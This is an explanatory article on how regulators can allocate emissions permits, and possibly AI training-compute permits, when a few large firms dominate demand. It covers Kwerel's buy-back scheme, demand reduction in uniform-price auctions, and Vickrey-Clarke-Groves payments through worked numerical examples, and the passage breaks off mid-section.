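# Allocating emissions or compute permits when a few large participants dominate

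## What a permit regulator needs to know

Under emissions trading, or cap-and-trade, a government controls pollution by capping the number of permits it issues for a period and letting firms buy and sell them. Each permit, also called an allowance or licence, entitles its holder to emit one unit of the pollutant, usually a tonne. At the end of the period, every firm must hand in one permit for each unit it emitted. According to the International Carbon Action Partnership's annual status report, *Emissions Trading Worldwide* (2026), 41 such systems are in force and cover 26% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions.

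To choose a cap well, a regulator has to know what permits are worth to the firms that use them, and mostly only the firms know that. Economists have devised rules that give firms a reason to report those values truthfully. These rules matter most when a few large firms account for most of the demand, but that is also when they cost the most to run. They matter less when there are many small firms, because each gains little by lying. The theory comes from work on pollution control and auctions. Permits for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, exist only as proposals.

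### Caps, permits and trade

A cap holds only if emitting without a permit costs more than buying one. In the European Union's system, a firm pays a penalty of 100 euros, adjusted for inflation, for every tonne it emits without a permit, or about 121 euros for 2022 (*Understanding the European Emissions Trading System*, by DEHSt, Germany's emissions trading authority). So each firm compares the price of a permit with the cost of cutting a tonne and chooses the cheaper.

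Trade moves emissions cuts to the firms that can make them most cheaply. If one power station can cut a tonne for 20 euros and another only for 80, the first can make the cut and sell the permit this frees to the second for 50. The second can then emit a tonne it would otherwise have paid 80 euros to cut. Total emissions don't change, and the two stations together save 60 euros.

Tietenberg (2010), in *Cap-and-Trade*, describes a standoff between economists and lawmakers that lasted for decades. Economists, following Arthur Pigou, wanted a tax on each unit of pollution equal to the harm done by the last unit. Lawmakers preferred legal limits on particular chimneys and outfalls, and they prevailed. In 1960 Ronald Coase argued that if the law made rights explicit and transferable, a market could value them and move them to their best use. Thomas Crocker applied this to air in 1966 and John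 Dales to water in 1968. Permit trading eventually attracted governments because a regulator who knows nothing about firms' costs can still reach a chosen total at the lowest cost. Firms trade until the cost of cutting one more unit is the same for each of them and equal to the price of a permit. The American programme for sulphur from power stations, which Tietenberg rated the most successful version up to 2010, used this approach to seek a cut of 10 million tons from the 1980 level.

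That argument starts from a total that somebody has already chosen. It offers no help in choosing one.

### How many, to whom, at what price

A regulator must decide how many permits to issue, which firms get them and what the firms pay. Programmes differ most on payment. The sulphur programme gave utilities nearly all their permits free by formula, held back a little under 3% each year for an auction, and refunded the auction money to the utilities. According to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026), the European system has raised more than 270 billion euros from selling permits since 2013 and given away permits worth about 255 billion.

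To get either the number of permits or their division right, a regulator needs to know what permits are worth. What firms pay for permits only moves money between them and the public purse, so it doesn't change emissions if the number and division stay the same. The payment matters a great deal once the regulator starts asking firms questions, though, because a firm that expects its answer to change its bill has a reason to answer inaccurately.

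Economists measure what a permit is worth to a firm by its marginal willingness to pay, the most it would pay for one more permit given how many it already has. For a polluter, this is the cost of the emissions cut that the permit lets it avoid. It falls as the firm gets more permits, because the firm uses each one to avoid its most expensive remaining cut. The regulator weighs this against marginal damage, the harm to others from one more unit of emissions, which usually rises with total emissions.

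The regulator should issue another permit if, and only if, it is worth more to some firm than the harm it would do. The efficient total is therefore the one at which marginal willingness to pay equals marginal damage. The permits should also go to the firms that value them most, which means that every firm's last permit has the same value. This total and division together make up the efficient allocation, which maximizes the firms' benefits minus the damage.

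### A worked example

*A Simple Auction Mechanism for the Optimal Allocation of the Commons* (Montero, 2006) treats the regulator's problem as a market in which firms' private demand curves meet a supply curve given by marginal damage. The example here has the same structure, with illustrative numbers and prices in millions of dollars. Permits are large blocks of emissions that firms can split. Damage depends only on total emissions, wherever they come from, an assumption that suits greenhouse gases better than smoke.

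Suppose three identical firms each value the x-th permit at 12 − x, and marginal damage equals X, the total number of permits. At a price p each firm wants 12 − p permits, so together they want 36 − 3p. Setting the price equal to marginal damage, p = X, gives X = 36 − 3X. The efficient total is therefore 9 permits, at a price of 9, with 3 for each firm.

Each firm's three permits are worth 31.5 in total, summed along its line, so the three firms together gain 94.5. Nine units do 40.5 of damage, leaving a net gain of 54. Without regulation, each firm would emit twelve units, the point at which another unit is worth nothing to it. The firms would gain 216 and do 648 of damage.

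Mistakes about the cap reduce the net gain by less than this. A cap of either 12 or 6, instead of 9, lowers it to 48, so a regulator who misses by a third in either direction loses a ninth of the possible gain. Dividing the nine permits 5, 3 and 1 lowers the gain to 50. Competitive trade can correct that division, because the firm with one permit would pay nearly 11 for another and the firm with five would sell one for a little over 7. Trade can't correct a wrong cap, because it doesn't change the number of permits.

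The regulator also cannot work out one firm's share by studying that firm alone. Suppose the first firm turns out to value its x-th permit at 16 − x, while the other two firms' values stay the same. The efficient total rises from 9 to 10, and the price rises with it. The first firm's share goes from 3 to 6, and the other two firms' shares drop from 3 to 2 each. Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1980) make the general point in *On Imperfect Information and Optimal Pollution Control* that each firm's best level of pollution depends on every firm's cost parameters, while each firm knows only its own.

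Firms don't know their own values perfectly. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), pointed out that even the engineers closest to production could not state in advance the cheapest way to reach every possible output. A firm learns much of this by producing. But it starts out knowing more than the regulator does, and that gap is enough to cause the problem.

Governments often avoid this problem by deriving the cap from a target. The European cap falls in a straight line, by 4.3% a year now and 4.4% from 2028, rates the EU chose in 2023 to meet its 2030 climate target. In July 2026 the Commission proposed slower cuts after that, 3.7% a year until 2035 and then 1.7% until 2040, partly because the current rate would take the cap to zero around 2040. None of these rates is calculated from what firms say permits are worth to them, so a cap set this way would be near the efficient total only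 by chance.

### Asking nobody anything

A regulator who asks firms nothing still has to choose between fixing the quantity, by issuing a set number of permits, and fixing the price, by taxing each unit and letting firms decide how much to emit. Weitzman's paper compares the two. With full information they give the same result, which in the example means a cap of 9 or a tax of 9. If the firms' values are uncertain, both will generally miss the efficient total, and the better choice is the one with the smaller expected loss. Translated from Weitzman's terms, which concern the production of clean air, the expected advantage of the tax is roughly σ²(w − d) / 2w². Here σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about marginal willingness to pay, w is the steepness of the firms' combined willingness-to-pay line, and d is the steepness of marginal damage. The tax is better when marginal damage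 rises more slowly than willingness to pay falls, and the cap is better when it rises faster. In the example w is 1/3 and d is 1, so the cap should be better. Suppose the regulator expects the firms' lines to start at 12, but all three actually start at 13 or all three at 11, with equal chances. The efficient total is then 9.75 or 8.25. A cap of 9 misses it by 0.75 and loses 0.375. Under a tax of 9 the firms emit 12 or 6, which misses by 2.25 and loses 3.375. The difference of 3 matches the formula.

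The World Bank's *Carbon Pricing Dashboard* (2026) lists 47 carbon taxes and 40 trading systems. Weitzman mentioned a procedure, which he credited to Dales, that improves on separate quotas for each firm. The regulator fixes the total, and a market divides it among the firms. Weitzman noted that the regulator must still decide what the total should be.

Dasgupta and colleagues found a case in which a regulator loses almost nothing by not asking firms about their costs. If there are many firms, and their cost parameters are independent draws from one distribution that everybody knows, the regulator can predict the overall pattern of costs quite well without asking them. Taxes set in advance then do nearly as well as taxes that depend on firms' reports. This result depends on the law of large numbers, so it can't be relied on when there are only three firms.

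### What concentration means

Concentration depends on participants' shares of permit demand, so the number of firms can be very misleading. If a hundred workshops that together want one permit join the three firms in the example, the number of participants rises from 3 to 103 but the market hardly changes. Counting sites does not help either. The European system covered some 12,000 installations in its early years, but a company that owns fifty of them can bid as one buyer. In a thesis on sulphur oxide permits around Los Angeles, Hahn (1981) therefore reported the market share of the largest permit holder.

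The size of the shares matters because the standard case for trade relies on a perfectly competitive market, where no buyer is big enough to move the price. In such a market, permits flow to their highest-valued use (Tietenberg 2003).

A second version of the example isolates the effect of firm size. It replaces the three firms with thirty small ones, each valuing its x-th permit at 12 − 10x. A small firm's willingness to pay falls ten times as fast, so at any price it wants a tenth as many permits as a large firm. Because there are ten times as many small firms, total demand is 36 − 3p in both versions, and a regulator who could see only total demand could not tell them apart.

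| | Three large firms | Thirty small firms |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a firm's x-th permit | 12 − x | 12 − 10x |
| Each firm's share of demand | one third | one thirtieth |
| Total demand at price p | 36 − 3p | 36 − 3p |
| Efficient total and price | 9 and 9 | 9 and 9 |
| Permits per firm | 3 | 0.3 |
| Price if one firm's line starts at 16 instead of 12 | 10 | 9.1 |
| Typical error in predicting the efficient total | 0.43 | 0.14 |

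The last row gives the standard deviation of the efficient total when each firm's line starts at 13 or 11, independently and with equal chances. The regulator's error is about a third as large with thirty firms as with three, because the surprises mostly cancel. The row above shows that the price of every permit rises by 1 when one large firm's line shifts up by 4, and by 0.1 when one small firm's line shifts by the same amount. A regulator who relies on reports would see the same price change whether the shift was real or the firm had made it up.

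## Why firms overstate or understate their demand

Whether a firm gains by inventing such a shift, and in which direction, depends on whether it has to pay for its permits. Suppose the regulator in the three-firm example asks each firm for a demand schedule, a statement of how many permits it wants at each price. The regulator then issues the total and the division that would be efficient if every schedule were true. If the permits are free, a firm that values its x-th permit at 12 − x gains by claiming 24 − x. The regulator then calculates a total of 12 and a price of 12. The two honest firms want nothing at that price, so the firm that overstated its demand gets all twelve permits, which is as much as it would emit with no regulation. If each firm has to pay the calculated price, it has a reason to understate its demand, because asking for less lowers the price of every permit it still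 buys.

Dasgupta and colleagues considered a regulator who does not tell firms how it will use their answers. They wrote that firms might then tell the truth because they have no better plan, but would more probably exaggerate the cost of avoiding pollution. In all the proposals below, the regulator announces its rule in advance.

### Kwerel's scheme

Kwerel (1977), in *To Tell the Truth*, proposed a rule under which both overstating and understating demand raise the price of permits. Firms report their demand schedules, and the regulator issues the number of tradable permits at which total reported demand meets marginal damage. It also promises a subsidy, equal to marginal damage at that number of permits, for every permit a firm holds in excess of its emissions. In effect, the regulator offers to buy permits back at that price.

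If all three firms in the example are truthful, the regulator issues 9 permits with a buy-back price of 9. Permits trade at 9 and nobody returns any. If one firm claims that its line starts at 16 instead of 12, the regulator issues 10 permits and offers 10 for each one returned. No holder will sell to another firm for less, so the market price is also 10. At that price the firms really want only 6 permits in total, so they return the other 4. If the firm instead claims that its line starts at 8, the regulator issues 8 permits and offers 8 for each one returned. The firms' true demand then raises the market price to 9.33, so nobody returns any.

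Both lies leave the price above 9. Montero's general explanation is that the market price is always the larger of the firms' true marginal willingness to pay and the marginal damage, both measured at the number of permits issued. The two curves cross at the efficient total, so the price is lowest there. A firm that buys its permits wants the lowest price, so if it believes the other firms are reporting truthfully, its own best report is the truth. Truthful reporting is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no firm gains by changing only its own report.

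Truth-telling is an equilibrium of the scheme but not a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best for a firm whatever the others do. If one firm adds 1 to the start of its reported demand line and another subtracts 1, total demand is still correct and the price is still 9, so these offsetting lies are also an equilibrium. *Getting Polluters to Tell the Truth* (Caffera and Dubra, 2006) describes truth-telling as one of potentially many equilibria. Montero doubted that firms could coordinate on offsetting lies without knowing the true total.

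The scheme also needs a competitive permit market, which is harder to achieve when there are few firms. Dasgupta and colleagues objected that Kwerel implicitly assumed a large number of firms, which rules out many industries. They added that the scheme becomes cumbersome if one firm's emissions do more harm than another's, because each firm would then generally face its own permit price, and the differences would encourage a black market. The price of 9.33 in the example assumes that each firm buys permits until the last one is worth no more than the price, which only a price-taker, a firm too small to move the price, would do.

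### Free permits with a buy-back

Montero pointed out that Kwerel never specified how firms get their permits, beyond assuming that each firm pays one price for all it buys. If the regulator gives permits away, a firm with permits to spare wants a high price, and the argument that firms will report truthfully fails. Montero proved that the scheme then has only one equilibrium outcome, in which firms overstate their demand so much that the regulator issues the most permits and pays the highest subsidy that its rules allow.

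Suppose each of the three firms gets a third of the permits free. If all report truthfully, each uses its 3 permits and gains 31.5. If their reports push the total and the buy-back price up to 10, each firm gets 3.33 permits. It uses 2 of them, worth 22 to it, and returns the rest for 13.3, so it gains 35.3. If the reports push both numbers up to 15, each firm gets 5 permits, stops emitting and returns all 5 for 75, which is more than the 72 it would gain with no regulation. Overstatement here leads to too little pollution and costs the public 225.

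A firm with a small free share and a large need for permits may lose when others overstate their demand, because it wants a low price. It can understate its own demand, but the lowest it can report is zero, which cannot cancel another firm's report of unlimited demand.

### Bidding for less than one wants

A regulator can avoid these windfalls by selling the permits. Khezr and MacKenzie report in *An efficient and implementable auction for environmental rights* that the European system, the California programme and the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, which covers a group of north-eastern US states, all hold uniform-price auctions. Each firm submits a demand schedule, the auctioneer finds the price at which total demand equals supply, and every permit sells at that price.

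In a uniform-price auction, a firm may bid for fewer permits than it wants in order to lower the price of those it wins. This is called demand reduction, and it can leave prices far below the competitive one, even with many bidders, as Wilson (1979) found in *Auctions of Shares*. Uniform pricing resembles the second-price auction for a single object, but in that auction the highest bidder pays the runner-up's bid and has no reason to lie. *Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions* (Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues, 2014) reports that the US Treasury partly relied on this resemblance when it switched its debt sales to uniform pricing in 1998.

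Ausubel and colleagues illustrate how bidders understate demand with an example of two bidders and two identical items. Each bidder values both items equally, at an amount drawn at random between 0 and 100. Each enters two bids, the two highest of the four win, and the winners pay the highest losing bid for each item. In one equilibrium, each bidder bids its true value for one item and zero for the other, so each wins one item and pays nothing.

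A bidder does not gain by raising its second bid above zero. The second bid wins another item only if it exceeds the other bidder's true value. Otherwise it is the highest losing bid, and the bidder must pay that amount for a first item that would have been free. Suppose the other bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. For a bidder with value v, raising the second bid b by a small amount ε wins the second item with probability ε/100, at a profit of about v − b. It also adds ε to the price of the first item with probability of about (100 − b)/100. Since v is at most 100, the expected cost is at least as large as the expected profit.

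The seller earns nothing, but could expect 66.7 if both bidders were honest. Together, the items are worth 100 to their winners on average instead of 133.3, because an honest auction would give both to the bidder who values them more. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Kahn (1998) worked out conditions under which bidders who want two units always bid zero on the second. They noted that a seller might see these zero bids as a shortage of bids, since in practice bidders would simply not submit them.

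Honest bidding is also an equilibrium in this example, but only because the second item is worth as much as the first. Ausubel and colleagues find that honest bidding stops being an equilibrium when the second item is worth less, as a second permit is. The zero-price equilibrium is then the only one in which both bidders follow the same strategy and bid more when their values are higher.

### Three firms and nine permits

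In the three-firm example, suppose the regulator auctions a fixed cap of 9 permits and two of the firms bid truthfully. Each of them wants 12 − p permits at price p, so together they want 24 − 2p. The third firm's residual supply, the number of permits left for it at each price, is 9 − (24 − 2p), or 2p − 15. If it takes x permits, the price is therefore 7.5 + x/2.

The firm values x permits at 12x − x²/2 and pays x(7.5 + x/2) for them, so it gains 4.5x − x². If it bids truthfully, it buys 3 permits at a price of 9 and gains 4.5. Its gain is largest when it understates its demand and buys only 2.25 permits, which lowers the price to 8.625 and gives it a gain of about 5.06.

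At that point, another permit would be worth 9.75 to the firm and the price is only 8.625, but the firm does not buy more because each extra permit raises the price by 0.5 on all 2.25 permits it is already buying. This adds 1.125 to the cost of an extra permit, which is exactly the gap between 9.75 and 8.625. The two honest firms gain even more, 5.70 each on 3.375 permits, so each firm would rather another firm held back.

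But all three firms face the same calculation, so the honest outcome is not stable. For firms with identical straight-line demand, Ausubel and colleagues derive the only equilibrium in which the bids are also straight lines. If there are I firms and each values the q-th permit at v − ρq, each bids v − ρq(I − 1)/(I − 2). Each bid starts at v, as the true value does, but falls more steeply. The multiplier (I − 1)/(I − 2) is 2 for three firms and approaches 1 as the number of firms grows. With two firms, no equilibrium of this kind exists.

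Each of the three firms therefore bids 12 − 2q, so at any price p it asks for (12 − p)/2 permits, half its true demand. This is an equilibrium if no firm can gain by changing its bid while the other two keep theirs. Those two together ask for 12 − p permits, which leaves p − 3 of the 9 for the third firm. If it takes x permits, the price is 3 + x and its gain is 9x − 1.5x², which is largest at x = 3, where the price is 6. So each firm gets the same 3 permits as under honest bidding, but pays 18 instead of 27 and gains 13.5 instead of 4.5. If one firm alone went back to honest bidding, it would get 4.5 permits at a price of 7.5 and gain only 10.1.

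A bid of 12 − 2q is the best reply to rivals who bid the same way, however many permits the regulator sells. If the firms know the cap for certain, there are many other equilibria. For example, if each firm bids 18 − 6q, its rivals leave it 3 permits at a price of zero, and each further permit it takes raises the price by 3. The firm does best to stop at 3 and pay nothing. Its inflated bids for the early permits cost it nothing, because they never set the price. Depending on how steeply the firms bid, the price can settle anywhere from 0 to 9. Wilson worried about this sort of equilibrium. Adding bidders doesn't eliminate it, because they can sustain the same low price with steeper bids.

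With identical firms and a fixed cap, emissions and each firm's share stay the same, so the direct loss is in public revenue, which is 54 instead of 81. Reported demand is also misleading, at 18 − 1.5p, half the true 36 − 3p. A regulator who took it at face value when setting the next cap would choose 7.2 permits instead of 9.

Firms still have reason to misreport their demand when an auction is combined with Kwerel's buy-back. Montero argues that firms expecting a low auction price would overstate their demand in the reports that set the total number of permits, buy the extra permits cheaply and return them for the higher subsidy. If a minimum price equal to the subsidy replaced the buy-back, firms would expect to pay that minimum, so they would understate their demand to lower it.

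### Why large firms hold back more

When firms differ in size, demand reduction also shifts permits to firms that value them less. A large firm has two reasons to understate its demand more than a small one does, because it pays the price on more permits and its own bid has more effect on the price. Suppose twenty of the small firms from the earlier comparison, each valuing its x-th permit at 12 − 10x, replace two of the three large ones, which leaves total demand unchanged. In the straight-line equilibrium, the large firm asks for about 66% of its true demand and each small firm for about 96%. The price is 8.51, and the large firm ends up with 2.29 permits instead of 3, while the small firms share the difference. The large firm values its last permit at 9.7, while a small firm values its last permit at 8.6.

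Firms of the same size also hold back by different amounts if some value permits more. In the earlier case, one firm's line starts at 16 and the others' at 12, so the efficient total is 10 and the efficient shares are 6, 2 and 2. If the regulator auctions 10 permits and each firm bids a line that falls twice as fast as its true one, the price is 6.67 and the shares are 4.67, 2.67 and 2.67. Ausubel and colleagues explain in general terms that a high-value bidder shades its bid more because it is buying more at the clearing price, so it wins too little and low-value bidders win too much. The division would still be efficient if all bidders shaded by the same amount.

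Ausubel and colleagues also proved that when each firm puts a constant value on its permits up to some limit, an efficient equilibrium exists only if all firms want the same quantity and that quantity divides the supply exactly. Suppose 9 permits are on sale and every firm wants exactly 3. A firm then wins either 3 permits or none, and its own bid sets the price only when it wins none, so it gains nothing by bidding below its true value. If one firm instead wants 4, two firms with higher values will sometimes take 6 permits and leave it 3. Its bid for the fourth permit is then the highest losing bid and sets the price it pays for the other three, so it bids less than the fourth permit is worth to it.

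The results are a little better for permits whose value falls as a firm gets more. *Assigning pollution permits* (Alvarez, André and Mazón, 2016) models an auction in which each firm's marginal cost of cutting emissions is a straight line. All the lines have the same slope, but each firm privately knows its own intercept. The auction has a continuum of equilibria, exactly one of them efficient. In some of the others, the firms with the highest costs get too few permits, and in the rest they get too many. Earlier work had found no efficient equilibrium because it required firms to bid their true value for the first permit, a requirement this paper drops. With very many firms, only the efficient equilibrium remains if the firms' costs are independent of one another. If costs are correlated, other equilibria remain however many firms there are. This is a concern for power companies, since the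 same fuel prices affect all of them.

Bidders also reduce their demand in experiments. Ausubel and colleagues cite Kagel and Levin, who found substantial demand reduction under uniform pricing, and List and Lucking-Reiley, who found it in online experiments with two units and two bidders. In auctions of sports cards with more than two bidders, demand reduction was smaller but still present. *Demand reduction in multi-unit auctions with varying number of bidders and units* (2014) reports that adding bidders or units can lessen it significantly. Even markets with many participants are often concentrated. In US Treasury auctions, for example, the five largest bidders typically buy nearly half of an issue.

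Competitive trade after the auction would correct the allocation of permits, but the large firm that understated its demand in the auction may also be the largest trader.

### Repairs that keep a single price

Kremer and Nyborg propose changing how the auctioneer shares out permits when firms ask for more than the supply at the clearing price. The usual rule rations only the bids made at exactly that price, while theirs would ration each firm's total demand in proportion. They assume that each bidder values every unit it buys equally. Montero points out that the change does little for polluters, whose value for each extra permit falls smoothly, because they have no reason to submit bids with the jumps in demand that the rule acts on.

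McAdams proposed that the auctioneer set the quantity after seeing the bids instead of committing to it beforehand. An environmental regulator can do this by setting the cap where the demand in the bids meets the marginal damage line. In the example, this means issuing p permits when the price is p. A firm that understates its demand then shrinks the cap as well as its own purchases, so the price falls less than it would under a fixed cap. If its two rivals bid honestly, the firm does best by buying 2.4 permits at a price of 8.8, for a gain of 4.8, compared with 4.5 if it also bid honestly.

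Some of the temptation remains, and all three firms feel it. Suppose each submits a line that starts at 12 and falls by s per permit, so that it asks for (12 − p)/s. One firm's residual supply is then p − 2(12 − p)/s. This grows by 1 + 2/s for each unit that the price rises, so one more permit raises the price by s/(s + 2). The firm stops buying when another permit is worth more than the price by exactly that rise multiplied by the x permits it is buying:

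12 − x − p = x · s/(s + 2)

The firm's best line therefore falls by 1 + s/(s + 2) per permit. In equilibrium this slope must equal s, so s² = 2 and s is about 1.41. Each firm reports about 71% of its true demand at any given price. Setting total reported demand, 3(12 − p)/1.41, equal to the supply p shows that the price and the total number of permits are both about 8.16. Both would be 9 if firms reported honestly.

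| | Permits issued | Price | Gain per firm | Public revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All firms truthful | 9 | 9 | 4.5 | 81 |
| Fixed cap, one firm holds back | 9 | 8.63 | 5.06 (others 5.70) | 77.6 |
| Fixed cap, all hold back | 9 | 6 | 13.5 | 54 |
| Cap follows the bids, all hold back | 8.16 | 8.16 | 6.76 | 66.5 |

The adjustable cap recovers much of the lost revenue, but understated demand now makes the cap itself too low. The loss to society is small here, about 0.5 out of a possible 54, because the firms are identical and the cap is less than a tenth too low. Montero found that adjustable supply fully solves the problem only in the limit of infinitely many firms, so his own auction adds a partial refund. Khezr and MacKenzie observe that earlier studies of adjustable supply all assumed the goods are worth the same to every buyer. That assumption may suit government bonds but not permits,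 because firms' costs of cutting emissions differ.

Khezr and MacKenzie's own design allows each firm only one bid, a single price for all the permits it can use. If the last successful firm cannot get everything it wants, the auctioneer gives it nothing and withholds those permits. The price is the highest losing bid. Suppose the cap is 9 and three firms want 4, 4 and 3 permits, which they value at 10, 8 and 7 per permit. The first two firms get 8 permits at a price of 7, and the auctioneer withholds the ninth. The second firm gains 4. Without the withholding rule, it could bid 5, let the third firm buy first, and get the remaining 2 permits at 5 for a gain of 6. With the rule, that bid would win nothing. Since a winner's bid never sets the price it pays, bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy.

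The design requires that each firm value all its permits equally up to a limit, and that everyone know the limits. The permits sold go to the firms that value them most, but some of the cap may stay unsold. With a few large firms, the unsold share could be large. If each wants 5 permits and the cap is 9, the auctioneer sells 5 and withholds 4. Khezr and MacKenzie regard withholding as a possible benefit, because they expect politically chosen caps to be too loose.

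They extend the design to values that fall with each additional permit by having each firm submit one straight line. All the true lines must have the same slope, and the auctioneer cuts supply if the combined bids have the wrong slope. In the three-firm example, that check would catch a firm that bids 12 − 2q. On its own, it would not catch one that bids 10.875 − q, because that line has the right slope. At an ordinary clearing price, that bid still gets the firm 2.25 permits at 8.625 each.

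The alternative to a single price is a pay-as-bid auction, in which each firm pays what it bid for each permit. Bidding low on the last few permits then saves nothing on the others, but a firm has a reason to bid below its true value on every permit, including those it values most. Ausubel and colleagues find that neither format is always better. When firms are alike, pay-as-bid often raises more revenue and allocates permits more efficiently, but when firms differ, it can misallocate permits that truthful bidding would have allocated correctly. In general, neither format makes it optimal for a large firm to bid its true demand.

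## Charging each firm for the cost it imposes on others

A firm with a large share of demand understates how much it wants because its own bid helps set the price of permits it would have won anyway. A regulator can remove that motive by charging each firm the loss its presence causes the others, calculated from the values the others report.

Suppose the regulator divides a fixed cap of 9 permits among the three firms, A, B and C. Without A, the other two would take 4.5 permits each and gain 87.75 between them. With A, they get 3 each and gain 63 between them. A therefore pays the difference, 24.75, whereas it would pay 27 at a uniform price of 9 per permit.

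The table compares the two bills for each of three possible reports by A, whose true line is 12 − x, when B and C report truthfully.

| A's report | Permits A gets | Uniform-price bill | A's gain | Bill for the others' loss | A's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.875 − x | 2.25 | 19.41 | 5.06 | 18.14 | 6.33 |
| 12 − x (true) | 3 | 27 | 4.50 | 24.75 | 6.75 |
| 16 − x | 5.67 | 58.56 | −6.61 | 50.53 | 1.42 |

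A gains by understating its demand under a uniform price, but not under the second bill. Holding back to 2.25 permits cuts that bill by 6.61, but the permits A gives up were worth 7.03 to it. A pays 7.5 per unit for its first sliver of a permit, because that is what another permit is worth to B and C when they hold all nine between them. The price of each further sliver rises steadily to 9, the value of another permit to B and C when they hold 3 each. These prices form A's residual supply curve, and A pays the price on the curve for each sliver. Buying one more permit no longer raises the price of the earlier ones, so A does best to keep buying until another permit is worth no more to it than the price on the curve, which happens at 3 permits.

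### Three problems with one answer

Vickrey's 1961 paper *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* took up the economist Abba Lerner's suggestion that a state agency could make a market efficient when it had too few traders for competition. Every sale of a good would pass through the agency. Buyers and sellers would report their demand and supply schedules, and the agency would work out the competitive quantities. For the r-th unit, each seller would receive the price that would have cleared the market if that seller had supplied only r units. Each buyer would likewise pay the price that would have cleared the market if that buyer had bought only r units, which gives A its bill of 24.75. For a single object, the rule becomes the second-price auction.

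*Multipart Pricing of Public Goods* (Clarke, 1971) is about goods that everyone shares at a single level, such as clean air. People have a reason to understate what such a good is worth to them, hoping that others will pay for it.

*Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) describes a conglomerate whose head divides a scarce resource among subunits. Each subunit's manager knows more than the head about what the resource would produce there, and may gain by misinforming the head. Groves let each manager keep the subunit's own profit and added a payment equal to what the head expected the other subunits to earn, minus a constant. A manager who exaggerates then gets more of the resource, but the payment falls by the profit the others are expected to lose. Giving every manager a share of total profit would also align their interests, but one manager's bad decisions would then reduce the others' pay.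 Groves noted that his payments amount to prices for the resource, and that these prices generally differ between subunits.

*Incentive-based Decentralization* credits Tideman and Tullock with the principle behind all three, which is to charge each individual for the cost of the choice to all others, or pay the individual for its benefit to them.

### The payment and the proof

Let vᵢ(x) be firm i's true benefit from a division x of the permits, and rᵢ(x) the benefit it reports. The regulator picks the division x* that makes the sum of all the reported benefits as large as possible. In a Groves mechanism, firm i then pays

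tᵢ = hᵢ − Σ rⱼ(x*),

where the sum runs over every firm j other than i, and hᵢ is an amount that may depend on the other firms' reports but not on firm i's. Firm i's gain is its benefit minus its payment:

vᵢ(x*) + Σ rⱼ(x*) − hᵢ.

Firm i cannot change hᵢ, so it wants the division that maximizes vᵢ + Σ rⱼ. The regulator chooses the division that maximizes rᵢ + Σ rⱼ. If firm i reports truthfully, rᵢ equals vᵢ and the two sums are the same, so no other report can get the firm a better division. This holds whether or not the other firms report truthfully, so truthful reporting is a dominant strategy.

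For example, suppose B and C both exaggerate and claim 16 − x. If A is truthful, it gets a third of a permit and gains only about 0.08, but it could not gain more by reporting anything else.

The proof fails if hᵢ depends on firm i's own report, because the firm can then use its report to influence hᵢ as well as the allocation. Suppose the regulator adds to A's bill a fee equal to the value at which A's reported line starts. If A reports truthfully, it pays a fee of 12. If A claims that its line starts at 10.5, it saves 1.5 on the fee and loses only 0.75 by getting 2 permits instead of 3.

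Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, gives a proof much like this one and credits the dominance result to Groves and Loeb (1975). Groves's 1973 theorem is weaker, showing that each manager does best on average by being truthful if the others also do their part.

The choice of hᵢ doesn't affect the firm's incentive to be truthful, but it greatly affects public revenue. With hᵢ = 0, the regulator in the example would pay each firm the other two's benefits of 63, or 189 in all. Clarke set hᵢ to the largest total benefit the others could have had without firm i. Each firm then pays the loss its presence causes the others, called the Clarke payment, which is 87.75 − 63 = 24.75 here. A truthful firm's gain equals what its presence adds to the total benefit, which for A is 94.5 − 87.75 = 6.75. This gain cannot be negative, because the regulator could always have given the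 firm no permits, so a truthful firm never loses by taking part.

A firm never does worse by reporting truthfully than by reporting something else, though it may do no better. For example, firm A could report that it wants exactly 3 permits at any price, and it would still get 3 permits and pay 24.75. Vickrey noted that firms are usually unsure where the price will settle, so each has a reason to report accurately over a wide range of prices.

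### Dividing permits and choosing the cap

Economists use the same formula to divide a fixed number of permits and to choose the cap. Dividing permits is a private-good problem, because B cannot use a permit that A uses. Choosing the cap is a public-good problem when many parties care about total emissions, because they all face the same total.

Suppose the regulator must choose between a cap of 12 and a cap of 9. An industry group would gain 10 from the looser cap. Two towns downwind would gain 7 and 6 from the tighter one. The tighter cap is efficient because the towns' combined gain of 13 is more than the group's gain of 10.

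If each town had to pay the value it reported, the first might report 5 and the second 4, each hoping the other would cover the rest. The looser cap would then win 10 to 9. Under the Clarke payment, a party pays only if its report changes the decision, and it pays the net loss this causes everyone else. Without the first town, the looser cap would win 10 to 6, so that town pays 4. Without the second, it would win 10 to 7, so the second town pays 3. The industry group pays nothing because its report doesn't change the decision.

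The first town would still pay 4 if it claimed a value of 100. If it claimed only 2, the looser cap would be chosen, and the town would lose a benefit worth 7 to avoid paying 4. The industry group could win the looser cap by claiming 14, but it would then pay 13 for something worth 10 to it.

Clarke designed his version for a good that costs money to supply. Society first assigns each participant a share of the cost of every unit, and the shares add up to the full cost. A participant who reports nothing pays the assigned share of the cost of the resulting output. A participant whose reported demand changes the output also pays or receives the net cost of that change to everyone else.

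As the number of participants grows, every winner in a division of permits still pays, and each bill approaches the ordinary market price, but payments for choosing a cap shrink towards zero because hardly anyone's report changes the result. Clarke estimated that contributions would exceed the cost of supply by 0.05% or less with more than ten participants, if each person's assigned share differed from their marginal value by an average of 10%. His formula gives 0.25% for three participants.

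A regulator that knows the damage from emissions can set the cap and allocate the permits together, using only the firms' reports. It counts itself as another participant, whose benefit is minus the damage. In the three-firm example with the cap left open, B and C alone would get 4 permits each, for a combined benefit of 80. With A present, they get 3 each, for a combined benefit of 63, and damage rises from 32 to 40.5. A pays 25.5, of which 17 covers the benefit B and C lose and 8.5 covers the added damage.

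If the regulator doesn't know the damage, it has to ask the people harmed. Each town reports how its losses rise with total emissions, and the regulator includes that report in the same sum as the firms' demands. Reporting truthfully can be a dominant strategy for every town and firm, provided that all of them face the payment.

### Pollution taxes built from reports

Dasgupta and colleagues turned the formula into a tax on emissions. Each firm reports its costs of cutting pollution, and the regulator calculates the efficient emissions of every firm. It then gives firm i a tax schedule that covers any level xᵢ the firm might actually emit:

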